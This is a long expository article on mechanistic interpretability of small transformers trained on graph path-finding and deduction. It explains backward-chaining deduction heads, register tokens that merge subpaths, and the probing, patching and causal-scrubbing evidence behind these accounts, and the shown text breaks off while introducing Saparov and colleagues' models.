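# Graph search, path-finding and multi-step deduction in small transformers

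## The tasks, the transformer and the tools of analysis

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It runs a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or other symbols) through a fixed number of layers and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Each run is called a forward pass. Many problems need several steps of reasoning, each depending on the one before. A model that writes its steps down gets a new forward pass for every token it writes, so it can spread the work over many passes. What it can do within a single pass is much less obvious. Researchers have tried to find out by training small transformers on problems with a known algorithm, mostly finding paths through graphs, and then examining their internals to work out what they compute.

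This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms of neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces its prehistory to 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which functions particular networks could and could not represent. An early landmark for transformers is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic. They analysed models of at most two layers, when GPT-3 already had 96, hoping that the simple patterns they found would recur in bigger models. Benchmarks cannot replace this kind of work, because a model can score well on a reasoning test by reasoning or by using memorised patterns.

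### Graphs and the problems set on them

A directed graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge points from a source node to a target node. A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge leads from each node to the next. If a path runs from one node to another, the second is reachable from the first. A tree is a graph in which one node, the root, has no parent and every other node has exactly one. Nodes without children are leaves. Only one path leads from the root of a tree to any given node, which is convenient for experimenters because there is a single right answer, whatever search method produces it.

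The model receives the graph as an edge list, a sequence of node pairs in the prompt. Experimenters shuffle the pairs because their order could otherwise reveal the answer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) uses random binary trees of 16 nodes. The prompt gives the edge list, then a leaf that serves as the goal, then the root, and the model has to write out the whole path from root to goal. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider class of graphs, directed graphs without cycles. The prompt gives a start and a goal, and the model has to produce only the next node on a path between them. Other experiments ask whether any path links two nodes, which is called the connectivity problem, or ask for a shortest path where several paths exist.

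In its simplest form, deduction is path-finding in a graph. Saparov and colleagues give an example with five rules about someone called Alice: if she is a mammal, she is warm-blooded; if she is a bird, she is warm-blooded; if she is warm-blooded, she can shiver; if she is a mammal, she has fur; and if she has fur, she sheds. The task is to prove that she can shiver, given that she is a mammal. If each statement about her is a node and each rule is an edge, the proof is the path from "mammal" through "warm-blooded" to "can shiver". The rules about fur and shedding form a side branch that does not lead to the goal. When Saparov and colleagues trained models on sentences like these, training went much as it had with bare symbols. Rules that need several premises together do not fit this scheme, because an ordinary edge has only one source.

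One small graph will serve as the running example. A start node R has two branches, a1, a2, …, am and b1, b2, …, bm, and the goal is am. The letters are for the reader's benefit only. In the prompt the nodes carry arbitrary labels, so with m = 3 the edge list might be

2→11, 4→7, 13→5, 9→2, 7→13, 4→9; goal 11, start 4.

Two edges leave node 4, one to 7 and one to 9, and neither edge itself shows which is correct. A model can choose between them by tracing back from the goal: 11 comes from 2, 2 comes from 9, and 9 comes from 4. This takes three edges, or m in general, and searching forwards from R takes the same number. A model that skips the search is right half the time.

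Every node after the first is easy to predict. Once the model has written 9, it can look up the only edge in the list that starts with 9, which leads to 2, and then do the same from 2 to reach 11. Each step takes one lookup and doesn't require knowing the goal. Nearly all the difficulty of a path of length m is therefore in predicting its first token, and models trained in the usual way on graphs of this shape often fail there.

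The number of edges that a solver must follow to tell the right next node from the wrong ones is the lookahead. Saparov and colleagues define it as

$$L = \min\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\},$$

where P is the path from start to goal, the S_i are the other paths out of the start that share nothing further with P, and the bars count edges. The minimum is there because elimination also works. If b1 were a dead end, one step along that branch would rule it out and the lookahead would be 1, however far away the goal was. In the two-branch graph both terms equal m, and in the example about Alice both equal 2. A large graph, or a long path, is therefore no proof that a problem is hard. In randomly generated graphs the lookahead is typically 1 or 2, and a model can score well on them with very little search.

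### What happens in one forward pass

The transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. At every token position it then keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. In the notation of Brinkmann and colleagues, the vector at position i after layer ℓ is

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}.$$

Here a is the output of the layer's attention part, and m is the output of a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each possible token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one layer writes there stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

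Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. At each position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions it can read, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to take a weighted sum of the values. The queries and keys determine where the head reads, and the values determine what it copies from there. Path-finding depends on this separation because it lets a head locate an edge by one of its ends and copy the other.

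Most language models also have a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. When an edge is written "source, target", the target's position can attend to the source but not the reverse, so the two nodes have to be combined at the target. Saparov and colleagues removed the mask from their models so that every token in the shuffled list could attend to every other.

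The best-known mechanism made of attention heads is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If the text contained A followed by B, and A now appears again, the head raises the probability of B. Olsson and colleagues, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), define it as a head that attends to the token that followed the earlier A and copies that token to the output. The mechanism takes two layers. In the first, a head at B's position copies in the preceding token, so this position now holds "B, preceded by A". In the second, the query from the new A matches this information, and the induction head copies B. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that one layer is not enough because B and the second A initially have no information in common, so the query has nothing to match.

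The easy part of the two-branch problem is almost pure induction. After 9, the model must retrieve the token that followed 9 in the edge 9→2. But 9 also appears as the target in 4→9, where the next token in the prompt is not a child of 9, so the head must distinguish sources from targets. Brinkmann and colleagues avoided this problem by using different tokens for a node as source and as target. The hard first token requires several such lookups in a row, each starting from the result of the last.

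The number of layers matters because heads in the same layer work in parallel and cannot use one another's results, so a lookup that depends on an earlier lookup has to wait for a later layer. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) state the general limit that information travels at most L steps in one forward pass through L layers. A longer prompt makes the computation wider, but only a new token, written out and read back in, adds sequential steps. The limit does not restrict how much each step can achieve. If every layer follows one edge, as in the tree-trained model of Brinkmann and colleagues, the number of layers needed grows in proportion to m. A layer that joined two long pieces of path would get further. Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) contains the matching theoretical result. No fixed number of layers can solve connectivity on graphs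 of unlimited size (assuming a standard conjecture of complexity theory), but a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the input length is enough.

### Three ways of looking inside

A trained model that answers the two-branch problem correctly might have traced the path or learned some regularity in the training graphs. Researchers use three main techniques to tell which it did, and each supports claims of a different strength.

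A linear probe tests the weakest claim, that some piece of information is present. The researcher records the residual stream at one position and layer over thousands of prompts, then trains a simple classifier to predict a property from it, such as which node is the parent of the goal. The idea goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). If the probe does well on fresh prompts, the property can be read from the residual stream. Its accuracy needs a baseline, though, and Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. A flexible probe may also compute the property itself. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes training the same probe on random labels, which it can only memorise,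 and subtracting that score from the real one. Linear probes tend to score higher on this difference, known as selectivity, than more complex probes do. This matters for graph tasks because the prompt contains the whole graph, and a strong enough probe with access to all of it could find the path unaided.

Even a perfect probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe recovers. Belinkov cites experiments in which probes recovered properties that were useless for the task the model had learned.

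Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation by replacing that activation and measuring the effect on the output. Suppose two prompts have the same edge list, but the goal is am in the first and bm in the second. A model that solves the task answers a1 to the first and b1 to the second. The researcher runs the first prompt and saves the activations, then runs the second and overwrites one activation, such as the output of a single head at the last position, with the saved one. The usual measure is the logit of a1 minus the logit of b1. If patching increases this difference, the activation affects the model's choice between a1 and b1.

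Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the swap matters. Patching from the correct run into the corrupted one shows which components are enough to restore the behaviour, while patching in the reverse direction shows which ones the behaviour needs. If the answer depends on two heads that must both be right, restoring either alone achieves nothing, but corrupting either breaks the answer. If each head can do the job alone, restoring either is enough and corrupting only one has no visible effect, so a researcher who tried only corruption would conclude that neither head matters. Some models contain backup heads that take over when the usual one fails.

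Patching also reveals only what differs between the two prompts. The edges are identical in the pair above, so a head that assembles edges produces the same output in both runs, and patching it changes nothing even though the model needs it. Finding that head requires a second pair of prompts with different edges and the same goal. Patching only part of an activation is even riskier. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes how a direction inside an activation can combine a component that tracks the difference between the prompts but has no downstream effect with an unrelated component that does affect the output. Patching along that direction then changes the output, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model normally uses the first component to produce it.

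Researchers disagree about how much patching proves. Heimersheim and Nanda are willing to call activations necessary. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that patching establishes an average effect on the prompts tested, but not that the component was necessary in a given case or that no other route exists. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence, which they blame more on unsettled vocabulary than on bad experiments. Their stricter reading seems safer for path-finding, where a model may well have two routes to the same answer.

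To show that a component plays a particular role takes a third method, causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced in 2022. It starts from an exact hypothesis, for example that a certain head outputs the node two edges above the goal. If so, the head's output should be interchangeable between any two graphs that have the same node in that place, however much they differ elsewhere. The researcher makes such swaps and measures how much of the model's performance survives:

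$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{scrubbed} - L_{random}}{L_{model} - L_{random}}$$

The three quantities on the right are the losses, or prediction errors, of the model after the swaps, an uninformed baseline and the intact model. For example, if the loss is 2.77 for guessing evenly among 16 tokens, 0.01 for the intact model and 0.30 for the model after the swaps, the hypothesis recovers about 89 percent. Brinkmann and colleagues use even guessing as their baseline, whereas Redwood shuffled the correct answers, so their percentages are not strictly comparable.

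Redwood Research applied this test to the textbook account of induction heads, using a two-layer model of ordinary text, and recovered only 35 percent. Several amendments, such as letting the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised this to 86 percent. Even a high score does not prove an account correct, because two variables that always coincide in the data pass the same test. If both branches always have length m, "the node m − 1 edges above the goal" and "the child of R from which the goal is reachable" are the same node in every example. No swap can show which of the two the model computes unless the graphs have branches of unequal length.

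Such graphs are easy to make, which is a major reason to study toy models. Causal scrubbing requires pairs of inputs that agree in one exact respect and vary in the others. Natural text often contains no such pair, while a program can generate thousands of matching graphs. The experimenter also knows the right algorithm beforehand and so has a precise hypothesis to test. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the Redwood post, said in a later review of it that nobody had yet produced a very faithful explanation of what happens inside a non-toy model.

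## Backward chaining, one step per layer

Brinkmann and colleagues trained a small transformer on the tree task and then worked out, layer by layer, how it finds the path. The model has six layers, each with one attention head, and 1.2 million parameters. It was trained on 150,000 random trees in less than a day on one graphics card. On 15,000 unseen test trees, it wrote the entire path correctly 99.7 percent of the time.

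Memorising trees cannot explain this score, because there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible trees that an edge list can tell apart, two trillion times the size of the training set. Brinkmann and colleagues put the number at 16! × C₁₅, about 2 × 10²⁰, where C₁₅ is the fifteenth Catalan number. Their count is too high because it includes trees that differ only in the order of siblings, which an edge list does not record.

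The model could have used a shortcut, though, since the same program generated the training and test trees. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, found that the program left a clue. It laid out the path to the goal first and then attached the remaining nodes in numerical order, so whenever a parent lay off the path, its child had a higher number. An edge from a higher number to a lower one therefore had to start on the path. They removed the clue, trained a model of the same size on 150,000 trees and reached 99.9 percent, counting only complete answers as correct. The published code, they found, had used the more lenient method of scoring individual tokens. A model of this size can therefore learn the task without the clue. On a version of the task that looks easier, where the model only outputs yes or no for whether the leaf is reachable, models scored 80 to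 90 percent with the clue and 50 to 60 percent without it.

### Why it pays to start at the goal

The algorithm inside the model is backward chaining. Write p(v) for the parent of a node v, p²(v) for its grandparent, and so on. Backward chaining starts at the goal g and runs through

$$g,\ p(g),\ p^2(g),\ \dots,\ p^k(g) = c,$$

where c is the current node, meaning the last node on the path written so far. At the outset that is the root. The correct next node is p^(k−1)(g), the one found just before c.

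Forward search instead starts at c and collects its children, then their children, until it reaches g. It must then work out which child of c led to g. Backward chaining also differs from a single lookup because it requires a series of lookups, and only the first can start directly from the goal.

A tree is easier to search backward than forward because every node except the root has exactly one parent. A search for the edge that ends in a given node therefore has one match, which an attention head can copy. A search for edges that start in a given node may have two matches. Because attention takes a weighted sum, the head would return a mixture of both children, and the next layer would have to continue from that mixture. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) compares search strategies on star graphs, in which k unbranched paths of m edges each lead away from a start node. Backward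 chaining takes m steps, and the model tracks only one node at a time. Searching forward on all paths at once also takes m steps, but the model has to track k nodes at every step. Searching forward on one path after another can take up to k × m steps.

Direction can make a large difference when a model writes out each step. When Maltoni and Ferrara trained a two-layer model to write the path from leaf to root, it reached 99.7 percent accuracy after two passes through the training data. When the same model had to write the path from root to leaf, it reached only 54 percent after fifty passes. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the same asymmetry mathematically. Its one-layer model produces the root-to-goal path by first writing the goal-to-root path and then reversing it.

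The six-layer model cannot do this, because it has to output the path from the root downwards. It therefore carries out the climb that finds the first node inside the forward pass, without writing the steps as tokens.

### What each layer does

At the position of each edge's target, the first layer's attention head attends to the previous position and copies in the edge's source. The position of B in an edge [A][B] then contains the whole edge. At the last position of the prompt, which holds the root, the same head attends to the goal and copies it in. Neither step depends on the particular tree, because every tree of 16 nodes has 15 edges, which puts the targets and the goal at the same positions in every prompt.

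From the second layer on, the heads at the last position act as what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads. A deduction head finds the edge that ends in the node it currently holds and copies that edge's source:

$$[A][B] \dots [B] \rightarrow [A].$$

A deduction head completes the pattern [A][B] … [B] → [A], the reverse of an induction head's [A][B] … [A] → [B]. Given "4→9" and another 9, a deduction head supplies 4, which is one level further up the tree, whereas an induction head supplies 9 after another 4.

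Induction heads and deduction heads both depend on an earlier layer, but in different ways. An induction head locates B by matching on A, so its keys must contain the A that an earlier head copied to B's position. This is called K-composition, where K stands for keys. A deduction head locates B by matching on B itself, the token already at that position, and then copies A from there. Its values therefore depend on the first layer, which put A there. Its layer 2 query also depends on the first layer, which brought the goal to the last position. Brinkmann and colleagues classify deduction heads as K-composition, but their formula for layer 2 doesn't support this, because it has the first layer's output on the query side and bare token embeddings on the key side.

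An example is the two-branch graph with m = 4 and the goal a4. The model has only processed trees of 16 nodes, but we can attach the seven missing nodes to the b branch without changing what follows. The shuffled edge list might begin b2→b3, a3→a4, R→b1, a1→a2. The order doesn't matter at the last position, which can attend to every edge.

| Layer | What the head reads | Nodes at the last position afterwards |
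|---|---|---|
| (input) | | R |
| 1 | the goal | R, a4 |
| 2 | a3→a4 | R, a4, a3 |
| 3 | a2→a3 | R, a4, a3, a2 |
| 4 | a1→a2 | R, a4, a3, a2, a1 |
| 5 | R→a1 | the same, with R now reached from below |
| 6 | no further edge | unchanged |

After layer 5 the chain has reached the current node, so the node reached just before it, a1, is the answer. The chain never includes the b branch. Once the model writes a1, that token becomes the last position. The first layer copies the goal there too, and the backward chaining starts again from a4, this time ending at a1.

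Layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. The first layer writes only the goal itself, so a model with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges in this way, or five in this six-layer model. Each layer has its own weights, so training has to produce a working deduction head five separate times. Paths in a 16-node tree can have up to 15 edges. For paths longer than five edges, the model combines partial paths that it computes at spare positions, called register tokens, and sometimes makes an educated guess.

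How the model stops is less clear. Brinkmann and colleagues observed that when the root is four edges above the goal, as in the table, the sixth head doesn't act as a deduction head. Two of them had already studied this kind of model in a hackathon report, *Interpreting Planning in Transformers* (Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues, 2023). They and their coauthors saw some positions attend to themselves once no further step was necessary, and suggested that the MLPs might check whether the climb has reached the root, but did not test the idea.

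### Testing the account

Linear probes support the claim about the first layer. Brinkmann and colleagues trained them on 8,000 examples to recover a complete edge from a single position, and scored them by F1, which penalises both wrong and missed answers and has a maximum of 1. At the target's position, the score rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. At the source's position, it rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, because the causal mask prevents that position from attending to the target, which comes later. The low score at the source also serves as a control, showing that this kind of probe can't recover the edge from just any position in the prompt. For a probe trained to recover the goal at the path positions, the score rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

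The weights provide a second check. A head's query and key weights combine into one matrix, which gives the strength of the match between any query and any key, so researchers can see where the head tends to attend without running a prompt. In layer 1, the relevant inputs are position embeddings, the vectors that encode where each token stands in the prompt. The strongest matches pair each target's position with that of the source just before it, and every position after the goal matches the goal's position. For layer 2, Brinkmann and colleagues took each node as the first layer would deliver it and compared it with the tokens in the edge list. A deduction head should match a node with the token for the same node as a target, and they report that the matrix has this pattern. Since this model uses different tokens for node 15 as a source and as a target, it had to learn the link between them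 during training. Beyond layer 2, the MLPs mix the signals too much for this kind of calculation.

The evidence for layers 3 to 6 therefore comes mainly from causal scrubbing. Brinkmann and colleagues swapped each head's output between trees that share the node the head should be writing (for layer 4, the node three edges above the goal) and grouped the results by path length. For paths of up to five edges, they recovered close to 100 percent of the model's performance. On longer paths, swapping the outputs of the first four heads still preserved performance, but swapping those of the last two led the model to make confident mistakes. The heads in layers 5 and 6 are therefore doing something else on those paths, at least part of the time.

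This failure makes the successes more convincing, because a test that every head passed on every path would be suspicious. Passing the swap test still doesn't show that a head matters, since replacing the output of a head that contributes nothing would do no harm. Activation patching comes closer to showing this, and Sheshadri and colleagues had tried it on an earlier six-layer, one-head model, using pairs of prompts with the same tree and different goals. Patching the goal's position before the first layer had a large effect on the model's choice where the two paths diverged. Patching it after the first layer had little effect, as one would expect if the head had already copied the goal elsewhere. Patching the position of the current path node had a very large effect. Together with the scrubbing results, this is strong evidence that the model works backward from the goal on short paths.

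Brinkmann and colleagues also removed the last few layers and trained a linear map to predict the next node from the output of the remaining layers. The predictions, drawn on four example trees with paths of 5 to 13 edges, illustrate the search at each depth more than they test it.

### How far the account carries over

All the causal scrubbing was done on a single trained model, and Brinkmann and colleagues cite work in which small changes in settings or initial weights led networks to quite different algorithms. Maltoni and Ferrara report that the findings held in the model they trained, but they examined attention and internal states without intervening on them, so their confirmation is weaker evidence than the original test. They also settled one doubt about the original set-up by showing that separate tokens for sources and targets are unnecessary, because a model can infer a node's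 role from its place in the pair.

The evidence for backward chaining is mixed on other graphs. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a second model, with four heads per layer, on graphs in which every node is reachable from every other. A node in these graphs may have several parents, so looking up its parent can return more than one match. The first three layers still contained heads that copied the goal and then attended to edges one and two steps behind it. But some heads in this model also attended forward, from an edge to the edge that followed it.

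Xu and colleagues found signs of backward chaining in a separate transformer, with eight layers and one head per layer, trained on star graphs with paths of three edges. With four or five branches, the last position attended to the goal in the early layers and then to edges closer and closer to the start. With two branches, attention was instead split about equally between the right branch and the wrong one. They explain this by elimination, since a model can follow either branch and choose the other if the first does not end at the goal. If so, a model trained only on two-branch graphs may never learn backward chaining. Their evidence consists of attention patterns, and they ran no interventions.

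The most serious limit is that Brinkmann and colleagues trained their model on shuffled edge lists but analysed it only on lists that run from the leaves up to the root. They write that other orders seemed to involve similar mechanisms with minor variations, such as different register tokens. The hackathon report by Sheshadri and colleagues suggests that the variation may matter more. On lists in other orders, they saw some backward chaining at the token positions of the edges themselves. The target position of one edge attended to the edge above it, and in later layers to edges further up.

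In the two-branch example, suppose a1→a2 comes before a2→a3 in the list. The position that holds a2→a3 can then also pick up a1 in layer 2. When the last position reads that edge in layer 3, it could obtain both a2 and a1 and climb two levels at once. Sheshadri and colleagues suspected that one of their heads was looking back two to four edges at a time. This extra chaining is impossible in a leaf-first list, because each edge comes before the edge above it and the causal mask hides later edges. The model still solves leaf-first lists, so it does not depend on the extra chaining.

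The limit of L − 1 edges is therefore established only for the climb at the last position, on lists in the one order that Brinkmann and colleagues analysed. It does not limit what six layers can do in general, and Saparov and colleagues found models whose reach grows much faster with depth.

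## Subgoals worked on in parallel, and the fallback guess

The climb at the last position covers at most five edges. Brinkmann and colleagues found two other mechanisms that help when the goal is further away. While the last position climbs from the goal, other positions climb from other nodes, and the last layers join the results. If this doesn't determine the next node, the model makes an informed guess among the children of the current node.

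### Climbing from several nodes at once

The extra climbing takes place at register tokens, positions whose own content is no longer needed. Some hold punctuation, such as the comma between two edges or the vertical bar that ends the list. Others hold the source of an edge, which is redundant once the first layer has copied it to the target's position. The residual stream at these positions can therefore serve as working memory.

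In the first layer, the attention head copies some node of the tree into the register. In the following layers, the deduction heads look up that node's parent, its grandparent and so on, just as they do at the last position. This requires no separate mechanism, because a layer applies the same weights at every position.

This example uses the two-branch graph with m = 7 and the goal a7. The graph has 15 nodes, and a sixteenth, b8, can hang below b7. The edges run from the leaves up to the root, as in the lists that Brinkmann and colleagues analysed. On its own, the last position would reach a2 from a7 by layer 6, one node short of the answer, a1. The example also assumes that a register near the end of the list starts from a4. The table illustrates the mechanism and is not a recorded run.

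| Layer | Added at the last position | Added at the register |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a7, the goal | a4 |
| 2 | a6 | a3 |
| 3 | a5 | a2 |
| 4 | a4 | a1 |
| 5 | a3, a2 and a1, from the register | R |
| 6 | R, from the register, as the parent of a1 | |

After layer 4, both positions hold a4, so the last position can attach the register's path to its own and gain three nodes in one layer. This is subpath merging, and here it lets six layers cover seven edges. In the models of Saparov and colleagues, merging happens at every node, not just at a few registers.

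Whether a register helps depends on where it starts. If the last position can read one edge or one register per layer, a register that starts at a3, a4 or a5 lets it reach a1 in time. A register that starts at a6 gets no further than the last position would alone, and one that starts at a2 shares no node with the last position until it is too late. A start on the b branch is useless for this goal. A single register will therefore usually not help, but seven registers with different starting nodes, drawn at random from the 16, would include at least one of the three useful ones about 85 percent of the time.

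Brinkmann and colleagues describe the joining as finding overlapping subpaths, but they don't trace how the last position selects the register that holds the shared node.

### How a register gets its starting node

To see which nodes the registers start from, Brinkmann and colleagues recorded the registers' first-layer attention on 1,000 trees and counted a node as selected if it received an attention weight of at least 0.3. The selections were mostly fixed. For example, the register at position 36 usually starts from node 6, wherever node 6 is in the tree. The first layer's query and key weights partly explain this, because for each of seven registers they examined, these weights match the register's position with the source token of a particular node.

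The register attends to a node other than the preferred one in two cases. If the preferred node is a leaf, no edge starts there, so the list contains no source token for the register to match. If the node appears only later in the prompt, the causal mask hides it. In both cases the register cannot attend to the preferred token, so the exceptions are not evidence that the model selects nodes by their usefulness.

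The subpaths stored by registers in the edge list cannot depend on the goal, because the goal comes after the edge list and the causal mask prevents earlier positions from attending to it. For a given list, the registers store the same subpaths whichever leaf is the goal.

"Subgoal" is therefore a slightly odd name for Brinkmann and colleagues to give these starting nodes. Their informal summary, *Finding backward chaining circuits in transformers*, describes random nodes that serve as subgoals. Research on automated planning uses the word more strictly. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) deals with subgoals that necessarily arise on the way to a goal, and defines a landmark as a fact that must be true at some point in every valid plan. On the way from R to a7, every node of the a branch is a landmark and no node of the b branch is, so a register that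 starts from a4 has a landmark by luck. "Subgoal" fits the part a4 plays once the two paths have met, because the last position then only needs to supply a route from a7 up to a4. It doesn't fit the way a4 is selected, which is closer to how some navigation software computes shortcuts across a road network before anyone enters a destination.

Training produces this preparation even though the ancestors of node 6 don't help predict what follows a comma in a shuffled edge list. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) describe two ways this can happen. In pre-caching, errors on later tokens train an earlier position to compute something those tokens need. In circuit sharing, a computation that is useful at one position also appears at others because they all use the same weights. When they blocked pre-caching in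 a toy task that needs two attention layers in sequence, the model could not learn the task.

Circuit sharing would explain why the deduction heads run at the registers. It explains the fixed preferences less well, because they depend on the register's position and the last position loads the goal instead. The preferences could come from pre-caching, or they may be left over from the random initial weights. Rofin and colleagues did not study path-finding models, so the question is open.

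### Whether the model uses the stored paths

Brinkmann and colleagues trained a linear probe to recover a register's whole subpath from its residual stream after layer 4, and it reached an F1 score of 92.82 out of 100. F1 ignores correct "no edge" answers, so a probe can't score well by giving that answer for every pair of nodes, even though it would usually be right. The probe's labels came from the model's attention patterns, which show what each head copied, so the probe tests whether the register keeps the information copied into it. Brinkmann and colleagues give no score for an earlier layer or for other positions, and without such a baseline the result is hard to interpret.

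The patching experiment is more convincing. The researchers overwrote the registers after layer 4 with activations from another tree and measured the effect at nodes with more than one child, where the model has to choose a branch. In ten runs of 1,000 samples each, the swap had no effect up to four edges from the goal, a minimal effect at five and a large one beyond that. The registers start to matter just where the direct climb reaches its limit, which would be hard to explain if they held something unrelated to the path.

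The size of the effect is less informative, because a swap replaces true subpaths with false ones, which may mislead the model more than empty registers would.

Attention knockout avoids the problem of false subpaths because it removes information without adding any. It sets the attention from the last position to a register to zero, here in the last two layers. Brinkmann and colleagues used it to find which registers mattered in a few example prompts, but did not measure its average effect. Three of those prompts contain two-branch trees, with nine edges to the goal and six on the other branch. Two registers mattered in each of two prompts, and one mattered in the third. One register is enough in principle. If the last position has climbed four edges from the goal by layer 5, and a register started from the node it reached, then layer 6 can add four more edges and reach the correct next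 node.

Experiments on large pretrained models support the idea that a position without useful content can store intermediate results. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) placed filler, such as rows of dots, between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, this raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 percent with no written reasoning. Intermediate values were readable at the filler positions. Transplanting the stored filler contents from one question into a second raised the first question's answer from about rank 236 to rank 15 among the candidates for the next token.

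Filler placed before the question did not help, whereas the registers in the tree model do their computation before the goal appears. These findings are compatible because a register near the end of the edge list can use information about almost the whole tree, while filler at the start of a prompt has no earlier information to use. A closer test would put the filler after the equations but before the quantity to be found.

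### Guessing among the children

The fallback, which Brinkmann and colleagues call one-step lookahead, raises the probability of the current node's non-leaf children. It depends on the heads in layers 5 and 6, which attend to the target position of every edge except those that start at the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the logit of its target and raises the logit of its source, and each node already on the path lowers its own logit.

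Suppose each contribution counts for one point. In the graph with m = 7, when R is the current node, the heads ignore R→a1 and R→b1. A node further down, such as a2, loses a point as the target of a1→a2 and gains one as the source of a2→a3, so it stays at zero. The leaf b8 loses a point, and R loses one because it is already on the path. The goal, a7, would also lose a point by this count, but *Finding backward chaining circuits in transformers* reports that the heads suppress only leaves that are not the goal. The nodes a1 and b1 each gain a point as the source of an edge and lose none. The rule therefore narrows the 16 nodes to the two legal moves but gives both the same score, since neither is a leaf.

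If b1 were a leaf, it would stay at zero and the rule would select a1. More generally, the rule finds the answer when every wrong child is a leaf, which means the problem has a lookahead of 1. Long paths in these trees often meet that condition. A path of 12 edges leaves only three nodes off the path, so most nodes on it have a single child and most wrong turns end quickly. Brinkmann and colleagues regard the rule as a pragmatic way to reduce the training error.

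Probing locates the mechanism in the last two layers. Probes at the last position identified the children of the current node with an F1 score of 0 after layer 4, 47.88 after layer 5 and 98.20 after layer 6. For leaves, the score was 49.71 after layer 5 and 95.76 after layer 6. Sheshadri and colleagues had probably seen the same kind of heads in their earlier model. They said the last two layers confused them, because one head attended from the path positions to everything except two edges.

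This count does not work for every tree. A node with two children is the source of two edges, so it would gain two points and lose one, and tie with a1 even if it were far from the current node. Brinkmann and colleagues write that gains and losses roughly cancel for such nodes, and show the contributions for a single example. Either the real contributions differ in size or something else corrects the result.

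Xu and colleagues gave every branch of their star graphs the same length, which removed the advantage of guessing. Their small transformer typically first learned to name any node next to the start, which is right one time in k on a graph with k branches. On paths of three edges, it usually went on to find the correct branch. On longer paths, it could still name a node next to the start but chose the correct one only at chance, and it eventually memorised the training graphs.

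### How much each mechanism explains

The three mechanisms differ in how they use the goal. The climb at the last position is search in the ordinary sense, because a different goal leads to different lookups. The registers precompute paths that do not depend on the goal. The goal matters only when the last position joins one of these paths to its own. The one-step lookahead seems to use the goal only to exempt the goal leaf from suppression. None of its three contributions favours a non-leaf child because it leads to the goal.

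The direct climb explains nearly all of the performance on paths of up to five edges. For longer paths, Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the causal scrubbing test but left unchanged whatever the heads in the last two layers read from the registers and from the target positions of the edges. This recovered most of the performance across the full range of path lengths.

This support is weaker than it sounds because the edge list consists entirely of targets, sources and commas. The exemption therefore covers much of what the two heads could read there, and perhaps all of it, depending on how many positions counted as registers. The test suggests where the missing information comes from, but it doesn't check that the registers contribute subpaths or that the targets contribute a guess, and it doesn't measure how much each contributes. Exempting the registers alone, and then the targets alone,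 would have given a rough estimate of each contribution. It is also unclear how the model weighs a joined path against a guess when they conflict.

The informal summary by Brinkmann's team concludes more broadly that a transformer can use parallel computation to make up for a shortage of sequential steps. Theory partly supports this. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that adding filler symbols enlarges the set of functions that a transformer of fixed depth and limited width can compute. In their experiments, two-layer models with filler symbols learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, while models without them appeared unable to learn this. But filler symbols add only parallel computation. The models analysed in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) gain depth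 separately, by running their layers repeatedly. In the tree model, more registers would cover more starting nodes, but the path stored at each register would still grow by only one edge per layer.

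## Merging sets of reachable nodes at every vertex

A model's search range can double with each layer, instead of growing by one edge, if positions throughout the prompt assemble pieces of path and every layer joins them. Saparov and colleagues found that small transformers learn to do this if the training graphs are well chosen, but less reliably as the graphs grow.

The model has to output only the next node on a path to the goal. If there are several paths, the next node on any of them counts as correct. The prompt has 128 tokens. Each edge takes three tokens (a marker, the source and the target), and the start node comes last, which leaves room for 41 edges. The main models have six layers with one attention head each and no causal mask. A program generated new graphs throughout training, 883 million in all, and discarded any that matched a test graph.

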